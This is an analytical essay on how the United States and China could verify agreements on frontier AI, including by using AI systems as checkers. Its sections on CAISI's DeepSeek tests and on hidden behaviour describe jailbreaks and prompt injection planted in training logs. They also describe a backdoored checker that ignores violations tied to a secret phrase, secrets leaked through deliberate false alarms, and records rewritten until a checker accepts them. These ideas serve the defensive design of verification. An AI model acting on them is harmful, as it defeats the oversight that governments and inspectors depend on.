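*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) again took verification between the two states as its main subject, examining how they could check commitments about the most advanced models. The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, published the paper on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, both Chinese scholars of international affairs, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the legal scholar Christoph Winter. The group includes people who study states and treaties, whereas computer scientists have led IDAIS.

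Shih and colleagues drew on past cooperation to consider the possibilities and limits of checking. They also addressed the need to turn a broad aim into a checkable claim before any inspection. "Our companies train AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, whereas "No data centre on this list ran a training job above the agreed size in June" specifies which sites to inspect, what to measure and which period to cover.

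Language makes this step harder. Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security", as the Chinese researcher Zhu Yan pointed out in *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary added that Americans tend to worry about catastrophe, while the Chinese are more concerned with specific harms from AI in use, so the two may mean different things by a "major risk". An AI examiner told to report "major risks" could give different answers depending on whose definition it had learned. The two governments would have to agree on the meaning before approving the system.

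Shih and colleagues discussed oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. These look similar to the audits, software records and chip mechanisms that IDAIS had named in Venice. The familiar form of oversight is an auditor examining a laboratory's test records, while infrastructure-based verification could use a chip that limits or logs what it runs.

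Proof is the least familiar of the three. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong explained that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also described logs that reveal tampering and record which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Such a proof would suit a host that fears spying. It can establish that a particular program ran, but people still have to decide whether running that program was enough to keep the agreement.

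In their abstract, Shih and colleagues do not give AI the role of checking compliance. Their approaches would still allow it, for instance by having an AI system read the records in place of a human auditor. The two sides would then need research and development that both trusted, which the paper also discusses. Shih and colleagues conceded that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries would take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

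### From experts to governments

Governments have sometimes been quick to take up scientists' proposals. The Pugwash Conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together during the Cold War. At their London meeting in September 1962, Soviet and American participants suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in a letter to President Kennedy to accept three stations on Soviet territory.

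The black boxes did not lead to a ban on underground tests. Khrushchev would allow only two or three inspections a year, and the Americans, who had first asked for about twenty, would not go below seven. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The precedent is only partly encouraging for AI-enabled verification. A secretive state agreed in principle to host a monitoring device, but the device did not remove the need for human inspectors, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

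The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 may have followed the same route. Yuyuan Tantian cited it as an example of how experts can reach a consensus in Track II talks and pass it to policy circles, where leaders may confirm it. The founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation that had long promoted such a channel, said they were now discussing with Chinese and American counterparts how laboratories might report incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a central figure in these talks, said both the channel and efforts to prevent misuse of AI served China's interests. Yuyuan Tantian called such topics "low-hanging fruit", and they are much easier to accept than foreign inspection.

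China's leaders also hear from scientists directly. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference that July that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in forming their policies, according to the organisers' account of Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). As a founder of IDAIS, Zhang had reason to stress its influence, and he did not name a policy that it had changed.

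Chinese signatures may be better evidence of their government's position than American signatures are. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans, as Soviet participants had at Pugwash, and warned that this could limit what the Chinese participants said. Yao and Zhang would probably not have signed the Venice statement if they had expected serious trouble at home. Their signatures suggest that Beijing tolerates discussion of checks between states, but not that it would let American inspectors, or an AI system they had approved, into a Chinese data centre.

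The signatories are also an unusual group. Guest and colleagues, including Fynn Heide, who now runs the Safe AI Forum, advised organisers to invite people who would engage constructively, for example because they were keen to work with others on AI safety. Their advice makes sense for a productive meeting, but it makes the participants' agreement weak evidence of what sceptics in either government think. The strategists who told Allison that talks were pointless would probably not be invited, and they may have more say over inspections in Washington than computer scientists do.

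The same guidance suggested avoiding military applications, because national security tends to make people think in terms of winning and losing. The IDAIS statements are therefore a poor guide to whether either state would open its military AI to inspection. Other dialogues do discuss military AI. A week before Xi's visit to Washington, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported a warning from American and Chinese experts whose work helps inform official discussions. They said that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, and urged both to prepare. A few minutes would be too short for an inspection, so any checks that could help would have to be in place already.

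## Doubts about trusting a rival's AI, and the answers proposed

The US and Chinese governments have both been suspicious when deciding whether to let in the other's chips and AI models, though neither has had to decide whether to let the other's AI check an agreement. Their decisions about chips and models are only a rough measure of trust, because trade disputes and the wish to protect domestic companies also influence them. But they are still useful evidence because, unlike summit statements, they cost money.

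### American chips in China

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, over alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) in its H20 chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

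China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia could hardly prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden features. The builders of an American AI examiner would face the same demand.

Chinese officials may also have wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. They summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the Trump administration let it resume H20 sales to China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The summons was fairly mild. Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

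The regulator also complained that American lawmakers wanted tracking built into exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's main options for checking where a chip is: inspecting the facility, relying on a company's own statements, or having the chip send a signal when it comes online. The signal's delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

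This checking involves no AI and no agreement with China, since the United States would be enforcing its own export rules. Still, China objected to chips that would report little more than their location, and an AI examiner would read far more. However, China had no say in the American plans, whereas it would help approve a shared examiner and could certify the equipment first. The episode is therefore better evidence of how China reacts to monitoring imposed by a rival than of what it might accept in a negotiated agreement.

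The dispute has grown since then. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 30 November Nvidia announced stronger export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Specialist cloud companies outside the United States that use Nvidia's chips will have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed that smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed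 agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, but they are not yet law.

Operators could evade even this simple form of checking by moving smuggled chips before a visit they expected, as Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept "periodic" audits as one way to comply, but Rehman argued that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

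### Chinese models in the United States

American authorities have been just as wary of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model unsettled stock markets in January 2025. Within weeks, Texas, New York and the US Navy barred its software from official devices. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence act requiring the Pentagon to remove the software from its systems.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its own tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading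 Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The most important finding for verification concerns hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. A state under inspection could add a sentence to its training logs instructing the checker to report them as lawful. An easily hijacked model would make a poor checker even if its builders were completely honest.

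CAISI's main findings did not include a deliberately planted backdoor. Its tests also had a political purpose. Trump's AI plan had required it to study "adversary" systems, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could quote him to argue against trusting any AI examiner built in America.

CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it was about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Two states could disagree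 in the same way about whether a model had passed a safety test, even if neither was lying.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run V4 on machines it chose without asking anyone in China. If an AI examiner's weights were also public, the two governments could each run it on machines they chose and test it as thoroughly as they liked before deciding whether to accept it.

### Hidden behaviour, leaks and plain error

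A rival's model could fail as a checker in several ways. It might pass every test but ignore violations whenever the records contain a certain phrase. It might reveal some of the secrets it reads. It might also make mistakes, which can do a lot of damage when violations are rare.

Suppose a checker catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful training runs. If it examines 10,000 runs and one of them breaks the rules, it will flag, on average, about 100 lawful runs and 0.95 violations. The chance that a flagged run broke the rules is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100), or about 1%.

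A second checker of equal quality could then examine the flagged runs. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will wrongly confirm only about one of the 100 false alarms. Both checkers will catch the violating run with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that a run flagged by both is a violation is therefore 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1), or about 47%. However, the pair will miss the violation about 10% of the time, twice as often as one checker alone.

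The improvement depends on the two models making independent errors. If both misread the same lawful runs, the second will repeat all 100 false alarms and the chance of guilt will stay at about 1%. If the second repeats only 10 of them, the chance of guilt will be about 8% instead of 47%.

An American AI checker and a Chinese one might share flaws because of how developers train them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, assert that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the output of Western models. If so, the Chinese model could have picked up some of their blind spots.

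A government would also struggle to tell error from tampering. Even a checker that nobody has tampered with misses one violation in 20, so a single miss does not prove sabotage. An inspector could test the checker on 200 planted violations and expect it to miss about 10. But a saboteur could have trained it to ignore only violations that come with a secret phrase, and the test result would look the same. False alarms raise the same problem. If an American model flags a Chinese laboratory, Beijing can say that Washington rigged the model, and the flag alone cannot show whether that is true.

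False alarms could also leak secrets. A rigged model could wrongly flag run number 4,817 to send that number to its makers, and the number could encode something from the files the model read. Nobody would notice a few deliberate false alarms among 100 accidental ones.

### Ways to depend less on a rival's model

The simplest answer is for each state to use its own AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow this, because it proposes separate American and Chinese verification efforts. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, in one place. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous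 physical access to the monitored chips, and intelligence agencies would help find any others.

The draft mostly relies on people and hardware to do the checking, but AI would fit into it easily. Washington and Beijing could each run their own model on the same records, and neither would need to care what was hidden in the other's model. But both would have to see the records, which exposes much more than a shared examiner that reports only "yes" or "no". The two models could also disagree, and the governments would then need another way to settle the matter.

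If the records are too sensitive to hand over, the two states could build one AI examiner together, or choose one whose code, weights and training data both can inspect. This makes tampering harder, though even an open model remains hard to understand. Openness also makes it easier for a host to cheat, because it could use its own copy of the model to test and rewrite false records until the model accepted them. To make this harder, the two sides could approve several different models and pick one at random on the day of the inspection, much as inspectors pick one of several identical radiation detectors. The host would then need false records that could fool every model.

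Another approach is to reduce how much the parties must trust the model. Cryptography can prove that the approved model ran on the agreed files, but not that its answer was right. The model could also point to evidence that others can check for themselves. For example, if it finds two log entries that show the same chip running different jobs at the same moment, a person or a short program can confirm the contradiction without trusting the model. This gives good protection against false accusations, but it does little about a model that deliberately fails to report violations, because others then have nothing to check.

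Human review has the same limitation. Reviewers could check the 100 flagged runs and clear most of them, preferably inside the host's building so that no records leave it. But if the checker had missed the one run that broke the agreement, reviewers who picked 100 of the remaining 9,900 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The host would also have to show foreign reviewers some of its secrets, which the AI was supposed to prevent.

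### The Chinese warhead experiment

The clearest Chinese interest in AI-enabled verification comes from nuclear science. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state laboratory, had developed a deep-learning system to tell real warheads from decoys. The system would help verify an agreement on nuclear weapons, not one on AI.

The system uses a "zero-knowledge" method, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physicists at Princeton had proposed such methods for warheads by 2014. In the Chinese design, a polythene wall with about 400 holes stands between the object and the detectors. The wall scrambles the neutron pattern so that inspectors cannot work out the weapon's shape. A neural network then detects from the scrambled signal whether the object contains weapons-grade uranium.

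The researchers trained the network on a very large number of simulated components, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others lead or low-enriched uranium instead. In the simulations, the network could tell the two groups apart without learning the design. Real warheads would be a harder test, because detectors are imperfect and a host could build a decoy unlike anything in the simulations.

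A host that trained the network alone could also teach it to accept a particular decoy. The two sides would therefore have to train the network together or be free to examine it.

The experiment shows that Chinese state scientists think AI could plausibly inspect even the country's most secret objects, but not that their government agrees. According to the newspaper, the researchers still had to convince China's military that the system would not leak secrets and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to accept it. China has also resisted the formal nuclear talks in which anyone would use such a system.

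### Whether the real obstacle is interest

Better technology would not help if one side preferred no agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that China would never accept a deal to slow AI development if it left China permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, if China refused a mutual deal.

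Dodge and Hochberg go further and oppose AI arms control altogether. They expect China to join an agreement only if it gains an advantage over the United States. They argue that it could gain one because American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat. They also argue that because China is behind, any rule that slows everyone else would help it catch up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and expertise.

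The first of these advantages depends on verification failing, because China would gain little from cheating if the United States could catch it. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this claim. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector can count. This is a serious problem for rules about how people use AI, but much less of one for limits on training, where inspectors can count the chips. Their evidence that controls leak includes smuggled chips and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud. The same leaks would weaken the policy they prefer, since it depends on keeping chips out of China.

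Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, replied in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement need not depend on trust. In her view, neither country gains from losing control of an AI system, so they could agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps to slow or pause when they appear. Her examples include a sharp rise in computing power and a growing share of AI research done by AI. An outsider might detect the extra computing power, but would need access to the laboratory to measure how much of the research AI does. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, but says it only has to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

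The case for an agreement without trust is strong when cheating brings a modest gain, but weak when it could decide the whole competition. Suppose that a state gains 10 units if it cheats successfully and loses 30 if it is caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 25%, the point at which the expected gain (75% of 10) equals the expected loss (25% of 30). Even a mediocre checker could detect that share of violations. But if a secret training run gave the cheat a lasting lead worth 1,000 units and the penalty stayed the same, the chance of detection would have to exceed 97%, and the checker in the earlier example catches only 95% of violations.

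Daley (2026) makes the same distinction in *Proving the Negative*. He considers an agreement under which each country declares its large training runs and lets a jointly run office check the records. It would give warning but need not cap what either side can build. It could suit two states that each fear surprise and expect any lead to be short. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, and Daley concedes that no method of verification can create a shared interest.

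He draws his main lesson from the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year of suspected underground nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell such a test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

Daley warns that better AI could make this bargain harder. A more capable model finds more violations in the same records, but it also infers more of the host's secrets. The host then wants to hand over less, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand more access.

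Two governments that relied on an AI checker would also have to agree on a number of inspections. With the error rates assumed earlier, one checker would flag about 100 runs as suspicious, far too many for a quota of three or seven inspections. Using two independent checkers would reduce that to about two, few enough for either quota. But they would also miss one in ten real violations, and each government would have to decide whether to accept that.
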